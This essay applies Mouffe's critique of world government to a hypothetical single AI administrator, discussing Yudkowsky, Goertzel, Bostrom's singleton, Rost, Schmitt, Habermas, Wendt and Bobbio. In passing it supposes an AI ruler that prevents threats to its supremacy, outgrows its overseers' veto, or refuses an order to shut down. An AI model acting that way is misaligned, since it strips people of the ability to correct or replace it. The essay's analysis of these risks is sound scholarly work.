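# Mouffe's case for a multipolar world, applied to a single global AI administrator

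## What is a global AI administrator, and what do Mouffe's terms mean?

A global AI administrator would be one AI system, or one centrally directed set of systems, that makes and enforces binding public decisions for the whole world. No such system exists. Writers on advanced AI have described versions of it since the early 2000s, sometimes as a danger and sometimes as the best protection against other dangers. In *Democracy in a Multipolar World* (2009), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that a politically unified world would give dissent no legitimate outlet and would therefore provoke violent opposition. Her argument is about world government, but it seems to count against every version of a global AI administrator.

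Suppose such an administrator allocates water and energy among the world's regions, settles their disputes and enforces its rulings everywhere. It rules that an upland region must release a third more water from its reservoirs to the plains below, because it estimates that this would improve harvests and health overall. The region's assembly debates the ruling and refuses it. Its members do not dispute the estimates, but they object that the change would empty valleys where their people have farmed for centuries, and they would rather stay and be poorer.

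The region can then ask the administrator to reconsider, but the administrator still makes the decision. A state in today's world could also look for allies, go to an international court, or resist the pressure and accept the consequences. Under an administrator with no equal, a region has such options only if someone has built them into the system; otherwise, it can either obey or break the law.

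### Jurisdiction, enforcement and the claim to know better

In this report, a global AI administrator is a system with worldwide jurisdiction, the power to enforce its decisions, and a claim to decide better or more impartially than people could. Worldwide jurisdiction means that its rulings apply everywhere, including to people who never agreed to them. A system that controls payments, power grids or the machines that move food can make a region comply without soldiers by cutting it off from them.

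The claim to superior judgement separates the administrator from a dictator with good software. It gives people a reason to obey, and it makes refusal harder to defend. Outsiders may admire rebels who defy a conqueror, but people who defy an impartial calculation look ignorant or selfish, so the upland assembly would have trouble explaining its refusal to the plains.

Under international AI regulation, people make the rules and govern AI systems through treaties and inspectors, so this differs from a global AI administrator. A company that dominates the market isn't an administrator either. A firm whose models run most of the world's offices has a great deal of power, but its customers can leave and a government can ban its products. It would come closer if governments began to enforce its models' decisions as law.

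It is less clear whether an AI system counts as an administrator when human officials keep a formal veto but cannot follow its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that legislatures can hand power to central banks, courts and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, assess their work and take the power back. An AI system far more capable than its overseers could reverse this relation, because it would understand them much better than they understood it. The veto might then have little effect, and the system would in practice be the administrator, whatever the treaty said.

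### What the proposals were meant to solve

Whoever builds the first superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) has to give it some aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that programmers have no special right to choose that aim for everybody else. They might also choose badly, and a sufficiently powerful system would make the mistake permanent. He therefore proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

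In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, a man named Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. The full proposal extends this idea much further. The system would model what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of the wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future.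 If the wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would suspend itself or call a programmer.

One of Yudkowsky's stated motives was to give living people no reason to fight over the AI's starting point. He imagined cautious, sincere al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence, and asked what advice he would give them, and they would give him, if neither side could tell the other to adopt its values. He thought both sides would recommend extrapolating from all of humanity, since neither could get the other to extrapolate from its own side alone. The argument works only for people who accept the restriction, and he conceded that he did not know whether two careful projects would find nothing to fight over.

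The essay also considers people who disagree with the result. Yudkowsky thought it silly, and even harmful, to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. He added that the system would have no moral authority and that nobody would be obliged to change their opinion to match it. He preferred that it not display its reasoning, because he wanted people to keep working out their own philosophies. The upland assembly could therefore still think the ruling wrong, and its present refusal would carry some weight in the extrapolation, but it would have nobody to take its objection to. Before launch, a "Last Judge" might inspect the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. Yudkowsky would let people switch the system off at that stage, but not steer it. He also acknowledged a real possibility that an extrapolated 80 per cent would vote to disenfranchise the other 20.

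Two qualifications count in the proposal's favour. Yudkowsky hoped that such a system would settle on a few intelligible background rules and leave the details of life alone, in which case it might never rule on reservoirs. He also meant the scheme as an "initial dynamic", a first step that could replace itself with a constitution, a legislature or something nobody has thought of. He called parts of the essay obsolete in the essay itself, two days after writing them.

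Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, thought all this was far beyond present science and suggested something more modest. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less skill and money, and that people will become steadily worse at watching for it. He proposed a system with intelligence somewhat above the human level, worldwide surveillance and control over a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission and would help to abolish disease and scarcity. After 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary, it would hand control to a more intelligent successor. The purpose was to delay the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence improves beyond human understanding. The journal version, *Should Humanity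 Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would delay the singularity forever.

When critics told Goertzel that his plan would require a world government, he answered that it would, "sort of". Either the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now, or one party would install the system without permission. His safeguards are more recognisably political than Yudkowsky's. The nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing what a strong majority of humans would oppose, and it would keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its goals. But the inhibition protects majorities, and the upland region is a tiny minority of humanity. The region would have only a right to petition, and the nanny would decide whether the petitioners were thoughtful.

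Both schemes are examples of what Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is much wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. All of these would be able to solve problems of global coordination, above all arms races.

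Bostrom offered the singleton as a tool for thinking about the future. He thought one was more likely than not to form, but he did not assume it would be good. He pointed out that when a single state goes wrong today, rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to more successful societies nearby. A region in a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, though a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Surveillance and other security technologies might also make a singleton permanent.

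A global AI administrator can be a singleton, but it doesn't have to be. An administrator that a coalition of states could switch off would still have worldwide jurisdiction and enforce its rulings, but it would lack a singleton's power to prevent threats to its supremacy. This difference may matter more to the refusing region than how wise the system is, because the region can try to persuade the coalition.

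By 2026 the question had also reached governance theory. Rost examines such an authority without proposing one, imagining a superintelligent AI that makes binding decisions within a limited field and without a democratic process. Rost tests it against six conditions. It must be legitimate and accountable, people must be able to correct it or shut it down, and the governed must have effective means of contesting its power. It must also decide only what lower levels cannot handle, and it must hold up under stress. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutional design might repair two of these, the limits on scope and the resilience under stress. The other two are the demands that citizens be able to follow the reasons for a decision and that they not live at the mercy of a power they cannot contest. Rost thinks meeting these would require new ideas in political theory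 itself.

The test is strict, because a proposal fails if it misses any one of the six conditions. Rost grants that existing central banks and courts do not satisfy all of them perfectly. The result also depends on an enormous gap in ability between the system and the people it governs. Even Goertzel's modest nanny involves a large gap, since he placed it as far above humans as humans are above apes. Another finding is that, with such a gap, safeguards that work independently in ordinary institutions begin to fail together, because each depends on somebody being able to judge what the authority is doing. A court, an ombudsman and a right to see the data would help the upland region very little if nobody involved could assess the ruling.

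Present systems are far from this role, most clearly because they lack authority. No government has given an AI system the power to overrule it, and no AI system has the means to make a state comply. It is harder to say how far they are from having the necessary ability. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Rost adds that such estimates vary a good deal with the wording of the question and have been moving earlier, while heads of AI companies speak of superintelligence within years. The tools for overseeing a governing system are also immature. Methods for looking inside AI models can identify individual features but do not explain decisions, and nobody knows whether a system able to resist correction would reliably accept it.

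### Mouffe's vocabulary

Mouffe taught political theory at the University of Westminster and is best known for *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which she wrote with Ernesto Laclau. *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar* (Mouffe, 2010) discusses right-wing populism in Europe, a domestic example that makes her terms easier to understand. In this example, a country's two large parties have both concluded that the global economy leaves no real choice about economic policy, so elections decide which of them will manage it. A populist party then wins votes by speaking for "the people" against "the establishment". The other parties respond with a *cordon sanitaire*, an agreement to keep it out of power, and denounce it as evil.

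Mouffe uses **the political** to mean the possibility of hostility between groups. She holds that this possibility can never be removed from human societies, because a group can only be a "we" by distinguishing itself from a "they". Most such distinctions are harmless, but any difference, whether religious, ethnic or economic, can turn hostile when one side begins to see the other as a threat to its identity or existence. The two large parties in the example believe they have left the old quarrel between left and right behind. On Mouffe's reading, they have only redrawn the line between "we" and "they" in moral terms, with good democrats on one side and bad people on the other. She uses "politics" to mean the practices and institutions through which people try to create order despite the possibility of hostility.

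The two parties' economic consensus is an example of **hegemony**, an order that rests on power and on excluded alternatives but has come to look natural. Mouffe holds that every social order is hegemonic, because things could always have been arranged otherwise. Calling an order hegemonic is therefore a weaker accusation than it sounds, since the term also applies to a generous welfare state, to any AI order, and to whatever replaced that AI order. An objection to an AI administrator in particular needs a different basis, which in her work is what the order allows its opponents to do.

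**Antagonism** is conflict between enemies, each of whom denies the other's right to exist or to be heard. Mouffe argues that the *cordon sanitaire* leads to antagonism, because people who regard an opponent as evil see nothing to debate and can only want the opponent gone. **Agonism** is conflict between **adversaries**, who attack each other's ideas, even fiercely, but accept each other's right to defend them. An adversary is more than a competitor. The two large parties are competitors, because each wants the other's offices and neither wants to change the arrangement. A party that set out to overturn the economic consensus would be an adversary, because one project or the other must lose and no neutral reasoning can reconcile them. Both sides would still submit to the same democratic procedures.

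Adversaries can do this because they share a **conflictual consensus**, which is agreement on basic political values but lasting disagreement about what they mean. In a liberal democracy, these values are liberty and equality for all. One party may think equality requires redistributing wealth, while another thinks it requires the same rules for everyone, and neither expects the argument to end. Mouffe thinks this disagreement is necessary because it gives people democratic sides to take. Without it, she expects them to gather around nation, religion or ethnicity.

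One difficulty with this scheme is that somebody has to decide whether an opponent accepts the shared values, and that decision is itself political. Mouffe says that the appeal of right-wing populist parties rests on unacceptable forms of exclusion, usually centred on xenophobia. The parties behind the *cordon sanitaire* could reply that they applied her own test and the populists failed it. Her answer is that moral condemnation does not stop such parties and only a real political alternative will, but that is a causal claim, which definitions cannot establish.

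Nobody seems to have applied Mouffe's international argument to AI, so this report builds the application from her own texts. Her terms make the upland region's problem more precise. The region needs a legitimate channel, meaning a recognised way to oppose an order without being treated as a criminal or an enemy, and some channels let an opponent contest more than others. Goertzel's nanny would listen to a complaint that it had misread its goals. That would help a region that thought the administrator had miscalculated the harvests. But the upland assembly accepts the calculation and rejects the principle that harvests should outweigh an old way of life. To be an adversary in Mouffe's sense, the assembly would need a lawful chance to get that principle changed.

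## Why does Mouffe expect a unified world order to provoke violence?

Mouffe thinks nobody who governed the whole world could give the upland assembly that chance. She explains why most fully in *On the Political* (Mouffe, 2005), a short book against the optimism of the 1990s, when many Western writers expected liberal democracy to spread everywhere and leave a world without enemies. She objects above all to cosmopolitanism, the project of extending law, rights and democratic institutions to the whole world, above the level of states. She would prefer a multipolar order, with several centres of power, none able to impose its model on the rest. Her 2009 article gives a shorter version of the case, and in *Agonistic politics in a multipolar world* (Mouffe, 2010), the English text of her paper on populism, she uses it to argue against the idea of a world republic.

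She never numbers her premises, but the three texts together contain the following argument:

1. Every political order rests on power and shuts out some alternatives, so every order is hegemonic.
2. A politically unified world would therefore live under the hegemony of one dominant power and its model of society.
3. The people who ran or defended this order would deny that, and would present their model as what reason, morality or the interest of humanity requires.
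4. Anyone who rejected the model would then look irrational, backward or evil.
5. Since the order would cover the whole world and recognise only one model, these opponents would have no legitimate channel through which to replace it.
6. People who oppose an order without a legitimate channel tend to become its enemies, and they attack its foundations, often with violence.

She concludes that a unified world would tend to provoke violent opposition.

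Mouffe's argument rests on the conceptual claim that political unity on a world scale always disguises somebody's domination. She supports this claim with philosophy, and no observation could refute it. If a world government seemed fair and its citizens seemed content, she could answer that its hegemony had come to look natural. She also makes a causal claim, which evidence can support or undermine, that people without legitimate channels for dissent become more likely to turn to violence.

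Either claim could be true without the other. A world order could rest on domination and stay peaceful for centuries. And a lack of channels for dissent could lead to violence even if political questions did have rationally correct answers, which Mouffe denies. Suppose the administrator's ruling on the reservoirs is right by every standard. The people in the valleys would still lose their farms to a decision they could not contest, and some of them might still blow up the pumping stations. Someone who trusts an AI to find the right answers can therefore rebut at most half of Mouffe's case.

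Hegemony may not require a single dominant power, since states could share control of a federation and jointly shut out alternatives. Mouffe expects a single ruler because she thinks that a unified power structure must have a centre, which would be the only seat of sovereignty, and that whoever held it could pass off their own interests as those of humanity. She rejects Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri's claim in *Empire* that global power has already become a network with no centre. In her view, the wars that the United States fought after 2001 disproved it. A global AI administrator fits her description better than a federation would, because by definition it has one source of final decisions, even if its hardware is spread across a hundred countries.

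It is less obvious why a world government would have to hide its partiality. Mouffe would exclude from democratic debate those who reject democracy's basic institutions, as long as everybody can see that the exclusion is a political decision and can go on contesting it. A world constitution could likewise state that its founders chose its values and could have chosen others, and set out a procedure for changing them. In the 2009 article, Mouffe answers that such a settlement needs a conflictual consensus, which requires a political community. She thinks no such community exists above the level of states, where only prudential agreements are possible. Her objection to a world government that admits its partiality therefore depends on the further claim that humanity does not form one political community.

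Mouffe claims with varying confidence that a unified world order causes violence. In *On the Political* she writes that terrorism has many causes and that she does not want to offer American dominance as the only explanation. She asserts a correlation between the unchallenged power of the United States and the spread of terrorist groups, and says that terrorism tends to flourish where people have no legitimate political channel for their grievances. Even Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, whose plan for a global parliament she rejects, accept something like this. Elsewhere in the book she is less cautious, predicting that enforced Westernisation "will lead to ever bloodier reactions". She is consistently modest about her own remedy, saying that several regional powers would not end conflict, but that their conflicts would be "less likely" to become antagonistic.

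Closed channels can have results other than violence. In the 2009 article, Mouffe warns that too much consensus makes people apathetic and turns them away from politics. She does not say when people will withdraw rather than turn to violence.

*On the Political* discusses the diplomatic sanctions that the other fourteen European Union governments imposed on Austria in 2000, when conservatives and right-wing populists formed a government there. The coalition had not yet done anything objectionable, and Mouffe treats the sanctions as a clear example of politics conducted as a fight between good and evil. Yet Austrians did not take up arms. They still had elections, and their government kept its place in the EU's institutions. Mouffe tends to assume that people who are called evil also lose any channel for their opposition, but this case suggests that they can keep one. An AI administrator could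 likewise think the uplanders selfish and still leave them a lawful way to win.

### Schmitt's criminal and Schmitt's partisan

Mouffe takes this part of her argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. She knows that many readers will find the choice perverse, but she argues that the force of a theorist's ideas matters more than the theorist's morals. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), Schmitt argued that politics is about distinguishing friends from enemies. He thought any religious, moral or economic difference becomes political once it is strong enough to divide people into friends and enemies.

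As Mouffe presents him, Schmitt thought that a state which fights in the name of humanity claims humanity for itself and denies it to its enemy, so that no treatment of the enemy seems too harsh. He contrasted this with the *Jus Publicum Europaeum*, the law between European states that in his account had kept war within limits for three centuries. Under that law, a state could fight its neighbour without calling it a criminal. Schmitt blamed the law's decline on more destructive weapons, liberal attempts to outlaw war, and the return of the idea of a just war. Once a war could be illegal, he thought, the people who waged it became criminals, and their opponents would feel free to do anything to them.

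Schmitt's *Theory of the Partisan* (1963) describes the fighter whom this change produces, the partisan, who has lost the legal protection that a recognised enemy enjoys. Without rights under the law, partisans find their rights in hostility, and the fight itself gives meaning to their cause. Mouffe follows the French philosopher Jean-François Kervégan in applying this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. She sees terrorism as a product of a unipolar order, in which one centre of power sets the terms for all others, whereas most commentators saw the attacks as the work of isolated fanatics. Mouffe adds in the 2010 paper that people who try to spread Western democracy everywhere end up treating those who refuse it as "enemies of civilization".

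An AI administrator would complete the legal change that Schmitt feared. Its jurisdiction would be worldwide, so it would have no foreign enemies, and anyone who fought it would be breaking its law. If the upland region is a state and its army holds the dams against an invader, international law today treats its soldiers as combatants, and the invader must hold any captives as prisoners of war. If the region were a district of a single world order, those soldiers would be saboteurs, whether or not the administrator hated them.

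Schmitt's reasoning is weaker where he equates being a criminal with losing all protection. In a decent legal system, a criminal has a lawyer, a trial, a fixed sentence and the prospect of release, and many soldiers have been treated worse by enemies who respected them. The *Jus Publicum Europaeum* protected European states in their dealings with one another, but the centuries he admired include the Napoleonic Wars and the conquest of much of Africa and Asia. The danger he describes arises when rulers treat people as outlaws with no rights. Whether an administrator would do so depends on its courts and penal law as well as on its claim to act for humanity.

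Mouffe accepts much of Schmitt's diagnosis but rejects his politics. Schmitt opposed liberalism itself, whereas she wants a better theory of liberal democracy. He understands politics only in terms of friend and enemy, which leaves no room for what Mouffe calls adversaries. She also borrows his idea of large regional spaces, though she notes that his concerns were very different from hers.

Mouffe also uses Schmitt to criticise George W. Bush, whose division of the world into civilisation and its enemies some commentators had traced back to Schmitt. She argues that Schmitt would have condemned this division because Bush drew it in moral terms.

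But unlike Schmitt, Mouffe holds that the right institutions can turn enemies into adversaries within a country. She therefore has to show why the institutions that cosmopolitans propose could not do the same for the world.

### The cosmopolitans and their replies

Mouffe's main philosophical opponent is Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of rational discussion. Liberals in the tradition of Locke give priority to individual rights, while democrats in the tradition of Rousseau give priority to the people's power to make their own laws. Habermas tried to end this dispute by showing that each side needs the other. Citizens can make law together only if the law guarantees their liberties, and only a democratic procedure can settle how to distribute those liberties fairly. If he is right, liberal democracy is an achievement of reason, not just a Western custom. Mouffe objects that nobody could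 then rationally refuse it, so every refusal would look like backwardness. She quotes his view that Asian societies cannot take part in capitalist modernisation without an individualistic legal order, and she takes him to be telling them to choose between their culture and their economic survival.

Mouffe also attacks Habermas's account of why democratic decisions deserve obedience. He thinks their legitimacy comes less from people taking part and expressing their will than from the expectation that open deliberation will lead to reasonable results. Mouffe asks who decides what is reasonable, and answers by quoting Schmitt: "Caesar is also lord over grammar". He meant that whoever holds power settles what words such as "peace" and "intervention" mean. An AI administrator ordered to prevent aggression would itself decide whether closing a sluice gate counts as aggression.

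Under Habermas's theory, a machine would not have a better claim to rule than a parliament just because it produced better results. The theory's expectation of reasonable results depends on deliberation that is open to everyone, so a machine that skipped the deliberation would have no claim of this kind, however wise its rulings were.

Habermas has other good answers. His claim about Asian societies concerns countries that want a capitalist economy, and he argues that human rights respond to problems these countries now share with the West, wherever the idea of those rights began. In a 1996 reply, which Mouffe quotes in the 2010 paper, he also warns that if no question of justice can rise above competing ways of life, the result is close to Schmitt's understanding of politics. Mouffe's alternative to Schmitt is agonism, which depends on shared values. But she has said that the world's regions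 share no values deep enough to make them one community, so Habermas can fairly ask what would keep their conflicts from becoming enmity.

Tambakaki (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism or agonism?*, compares Mouffe's and Habermas's models of world order. She judges Mouffe's the more powerful as criticism and thinks Mouffe convincingly exposes the philosophical assumptions on which Habermas relies. She credits Habermas with building on existing global institutions and international law. This is a practical advantage, because two states in a dispute over a river can already take their case to a court, whereas a balance of power provides no body to hear it.

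David Held and Daniele Archibugi, who edited *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (1995), describe the institutions in more detail. Archibugi would keep states but add a level of representation above them, so that individuals could influence global affairs whatever the situation in their own country. Held would begin with a more representative UN Security Council, a second UN chamber, a new human rights court, and an international military force to intervene against states that repeatedly violate rights. In the long term, he wants an assembly of all democratic states and agencies with authority over major global questions, from health to war. States would transfer a growing share of their military capacity to global institutions.

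Mouffe calls Held's project a progressive alternative to the free-market order led by the United States, but still expects it to place more people under Western control. She asks who would decide which states count as democratic. She repeats the Italian philosopher Danilo Zolo's objection that the UN's members are far too unequal in power for anyone to make the organisation stronger and more democratic at once. She also draws on the international relations scholar David Chandler, who considers the new rights of world citizens fictitious because citizens would have no mechanism for holding anyone to account for them. He also objects that interventions carried out in the name of these rights would override a right of self-government that many people already have.

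Mouffe takes the point that bears most directly on the reservoirs from Robert Dahl, the American theorist of democracy. Every collective decision brings losses as well as gains, and they fall on different people, so somebody must decide how to weigh them and by whose criteria. Dahl thought this was hard within a country and almost impossible among peoples of very different size and power, and he concluded that international bodies could be useful but not democratic.

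Mouffe says that every form of cosmopolitanism assumes a consensus beyond conflict. Held's best defence is his own principles, which include consent, collective decisions by vote, and subsidiarity, the rule that decisions should stay as close as possible to the people they affect. People who expected everyone to agree would not need to vote, and in an assembly that votes, some members lose and try again. Archibugi can add that a person whose own government refuses to listen would gain a second place to be heard.

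Mouffe's objection about membership is stronger. An assembly of democratic states gives other states no vote, although its decisions on war and the environment would affect them. Held's and Archibugi's replies do not justify an AI administrator, because neither proposes rule by a machine. But they do show that a unified order would not necessarily lack legitimate channels for dissent.

### A cosmopolitan who accepts her theory

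Allan Dreyer Hansen, a political theorist at Roskilde University in Denmark, accepts much of Mouffe's theory but thinks she has misapplied it. In her early work with Laclau, a group is hegemonic when it manages for a time to speak for the whole. Hansen argues in *Multipolarity or cosmopolitanism?* (2014), an early conference draft, that Mouffe uses the word more narrowly in her later writing on world politics, to mean plain domination.

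Under the older meaning, a universal value such as liberty for all always differs from how those in power apply it, and their opponents can use that difference against them. People who fight Western aggression, for example, regularly appeal to the liberty and equality that the West professes. Under the newer meaning, these values belong to the West and other regions have different ones. Hansen finds this close to cultural conservatism.

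He answers each of Mouffe's objections. Cosmopolitans may be wrong to think their project neutral, he argues, but a project can be right even if its supporters misdescribe it. The complaint about lost self-government holds only if people governed themselves beforehand, and interventions usually target countries where they did not. He grants that a single global model would probably provoke strong resistance. But democracies also have enemies at home, and on Mouffe's own account they exclude them. If hostility discredited the attempt to build democracy worldwide, it would also discredit democracy within a country.

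Hansen concludes that several regional powers may be the best arrangement for now, because no institutions exist that could act legitimately for the whole world. He treats this as a strategy, to be judged by the aim of liberty and equality for everyone. Mouffe does not discard human rights, but in the 2009 article she would let each culture find its own way to protect the dignity of the person. She cites the view that "harmony" plays the role in Asian thought that "liberty" plays in Europe. Hansen asks what a government might do to individuals to restore harmony, and says that any substitute for rights should have to pass the test of liberty and equality.

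His argument refutes the idea that violent resistance proves cosmopolitan values wrong, but it doesn't challenge Mouffe's forecast of violence, which he accepts. Mouffe could also defend her distinction between a country and the world without appealing to culture. A democracy excludes fairly few people, and they may be able to move somewhere more congenial. A world government would probably have many more opponents to exclude, and they would have nowhere else to go.

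### Does every "we" need a "they"?

Hansen's cosmopolitan aim and the candid world constitution would both fail if humanity could never be one political community. Mouffe argues that it could not, because a democracy needs a people with a common identity, a common identity exists only in contrast to outsiders, and humanity has no outsiders. A democracy of all humanity would therefore be a contradiction in terms. Political theorists call the view behind this argument the "particularist thesis". *Le don d’hospitalité. Quand recevoir, c’est donner* lists Mouffe among the thesis's supporters, along with David Miller, Alasdair MacIntyre and Dominique Schnapper, who often have little in common except their doubts about cosmopolitanism.

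The strongest objection to the thesis that a collective identity requires an other is logical. In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, the political philosopher Abizadeh (2005) traces the thesis to two arguments about individuals. Hegel held that I can see myself as a self only if another self recognises me, and Charles Taylor held that a sense of self develops only in dialogue. Abizadeh thinks that anyone who applies these arguments to groups commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must need whatever its parts need. Violinists in an orchestra need other musicians, but that doesn't mean the orchestra needs another orchestra. Members of a world community could likewise recognise and argue with one another without the community needing another community outside it.

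Abizadeh also thinks that Schmitt confused internal sovereignty, which is final authority over the people in a territory, with external sovereignty, which is independence from other states. A world state could have full internal sovereignty with nobody outside it. It is easy to believe that political authority requires there to be foreigners because existing states have both kinds of sovereignty.

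Abizadeh argues that Mouffe confuses difference with alterity. In his view, an identity has to differ from something, but not necessarily from another group of living people. Many Germans, for example, understand their democracy partly in contrast to their country's past, and a world community could see itself in contrast to a past of war. Abizadeh denies only that a global identity is impossible or confused. He does not say that it is likely, and he allows that it may face many obstacles.

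Mouffe could concede the logic and keep much of her case. People who defined humanity against its barbarous past would sooner or later meet someone they saw as a barbarian, and might treat that person as Schmitt predicted. Hansen sees this danger and suggests speaking of democratic citizens of the world instead of humanity. People who refused the democratic rules would then be outside a political association, and nobody would have to call them inhuman.

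Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist then at the University of Chicago, goes much further than Abizadeh. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that a struggle for recognition is driving history towards a single state with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence. People and groups want others to accept them as equals, and he thinks only a world state can make that acceptance secure. Without one, peaceful states can still face an aggressor after a revolution in a neighbouring country. Even if all states promise to defend one another, each remains sovereign and can break its promise.

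Recognition that depends on the goodwill of the strong is closer to charity than to a right, and Wendt expects individuals and small states to press for recognition until it becomes an enforceable duty. The great powers can resist for a time, but as destructive weapons spread, the weak will be able to threaten them. Wendt thinks a rational great power would then prefer a shared law.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little apart from death lies beyond the power of human choice. The objection seems fair, but Mouffe's premise is doubtful even if a world state is merely possible. Wendt himself considers the missing "they" and asks who would recognise a world state if no one were outside it. Part of his answer is that its own members would. They and the state would recognise each other, and each would limit what the other could do, as citizens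 and governments do now. He also thinks that a world state would have to embrace nationalism, because a larger identity is stable only when it recognises the differences within it.

Wendt and Mouffe both expect people to fight rulers who deny their standing, but they disagree about whether a world government could grant that standing. Wendt thinks a world state that held a monopoly of force but did not treat its subjects as equals would be an empire, and that the struggle for recognition would continue inside it. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, either the conquered peoples would have revolted or the conquerors would have had to recognise them.

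An AI administrator would have trouble meeting Wendt's conditions. The members of his world state can constrain it, but people could hardly constrain a system as far beyond their understanding as the one Rost imagines. Wendt also insists that recognition counts only when it is freely given, and a system built to respect people may have no choice about doing so. He is confident that an empire could not last, but he assumes that its subjects can rebel. Bostrom's worry about permanent surveillance puts that assumption in doubt, because people under such surveillance would still have their grievance but might never revolt.

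### Could an AI ruler be the missing "they"?

Mouffe and Wendt both have human rulers in mind. A nonhuman ruler would change the problem, because humanity would have an outsider, which it now lacks.

The hope that an outsider might unite the world is familiar from science fiction. In *Strangers when we meet*, an essay on identity and solidarity, Naidoo discusses *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a film in which a visitor from space warns the people of the world to keep their violence to themselves. The visitor's own civilisation has handed its policing over to robots. Naidoo doubts that a common problem is enough to unite the world. There is still no neutral idea of humanity to which everyone can belong, even though one might expect the urgency of climate change to make identity politics less important.

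The same doubt applies to an AI ruler. On Schmitt's account, a difference becomes political only when it is strong enough to sort people into friends and enemies, and the difference between humans and machines might not be that strong. The people of the plains gain from the reservoir ruling and have a reason to defend the administrator, so the uplanders may come to see the plains people as the enemy at least as much as they do the machine. Any ruler whose decisions produce winners and losers will divide the people it rules. An administrator that chose its losers carefully could keep most of humanity on its side for a long time.

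Suppose, however, that people everywhere did come to see the administrator as alien, perhaps because it made an error that hurt every region or refused an order to shut down. Humanity might then become a "we" in Mouffe's full sense, but one formed against its own government. By uniting the plains and the uplands against it, the administrator would have created the one coalition large enough to oppose it. That coalition might not last, since independence movements have often united peoples who quarrelled as soon as the empire had gone.

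The designers of an administrator could try to prevent this by presenting the system as humanity's own will, on the model of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. People might then find it harder to think of it as "they". But anyone who resisted it would seem to be resisting humanity, and a wiser version of themselves as well. This is Schmitt's problem in its worst form, because the opponents of an openly alien ruler could at least claim to speak for human beings.

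Mouffe's idea of the adversary suggests a better relation. People could regard the administrator as an outsider with whom they disagree about principles, obey its rulings for now, and work lawfully to change those principles or replace the system. Human governments tolerate such opposition partly because today's ministers expect to be in opposition one day. An administrator that never leaves office would not expect this, so its tolerance would have to come from its design or from people with the power to enforce it.

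## Could an AI be a neutral judge over all states?

A ruler that never leaves office would be easier to accept if it were neutral. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio wanted states to create something similar, a third-party judge with the force to settle their disputes. In her 2009 article, Mouffe uses his plan to show what she thinks goes wrong when people try to unify the world politically.

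Bobbio started from Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of everyone against everyone by submitting to a common ruler. Bobbio thought states could do the same in two steps. They would first make a **pact of association**, a permanent treaty of non-aggression with agreed rules for resolving their disputes. They would then make a **pact of submission**, giving a common authority the force to make them keep the first pact.

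The two pacts separate three stages. In the polemical stage, only force settles conflicts. In the agonistic stage, which follows the pact of association, states give up force against one another and negotiate. (Bobbio uses "agonistic" more loosely than Mouffe, whose adversaries also share political values.) The pacific stage begins with the pact of submission, which lets a judge enforce what the states have agreed.

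Bobbio thought the United Nations had brought the world partway to having a judge over all states. The UN is a judge without coercive power, because states have kept their armies. If the upland region were a sovereign state today, an international court might order it to release the water, but the region could keep its sluices shut. Bobbio's full judge would hold the only legitimate military force above the states and could use it to open the sluices.

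Hobbes believed that states could make neither pact, and the ruler he imagined within a state was an autocrat. Bobbio wanted his judge to be democratic so that its power would not become oppressive, so he wanted democratic states to create it. He admitted that this was circular, because states can become democratic only in a fully democratic international society, which can exist only if its members are already democratic. He hoped that the growing number of democracies would gradually solve the problem.

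Mouffe's objection would stand even if every state became a democracy. She thinks a unified world must have a dominant power at its centre, so Bobbio's judge "could only be a global hegemon". She wants states to abandon the pact of submission and live with practical agreements, which are always precarious.

Mouffe's conclusion depends on the premise that every order is hegemonic, but it also assumes that a judge's force and opinions must belong to one of the powers it judges. That assumption is reasonable for human judges and armies, but an AI might be an exception.

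### A judge with no country

An AI has no nation, class or career to bias its judgment. An empire has a homeland, a great power has allies, and an international judge has a nationality, a social background and perhaps hopes of another post. The AI would gain nothing if the plains prospered, and the plains could not influence it by offering it a job.

People could also inspect the AI's rules before submitting to it. They could give it the same dispute thousands of times, changing only the names of the states, and see whether the ruling changed. This test wouldn't work on a human judge, who would recognize the dispute by the second case. Two governments that distrusted each other could each run the tests with their own engineers.

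Such a judge might even break Bobbio's circle, because if its fairness came from its design, kingdoms and republics could submit to it without first adopting the same form of government. But Bobbio relied on democratic control to keep the judge from becoming an oppressor. If states gave up that control because they trusted the AI, they would be subject to an autocrat like the one Hobbes described.

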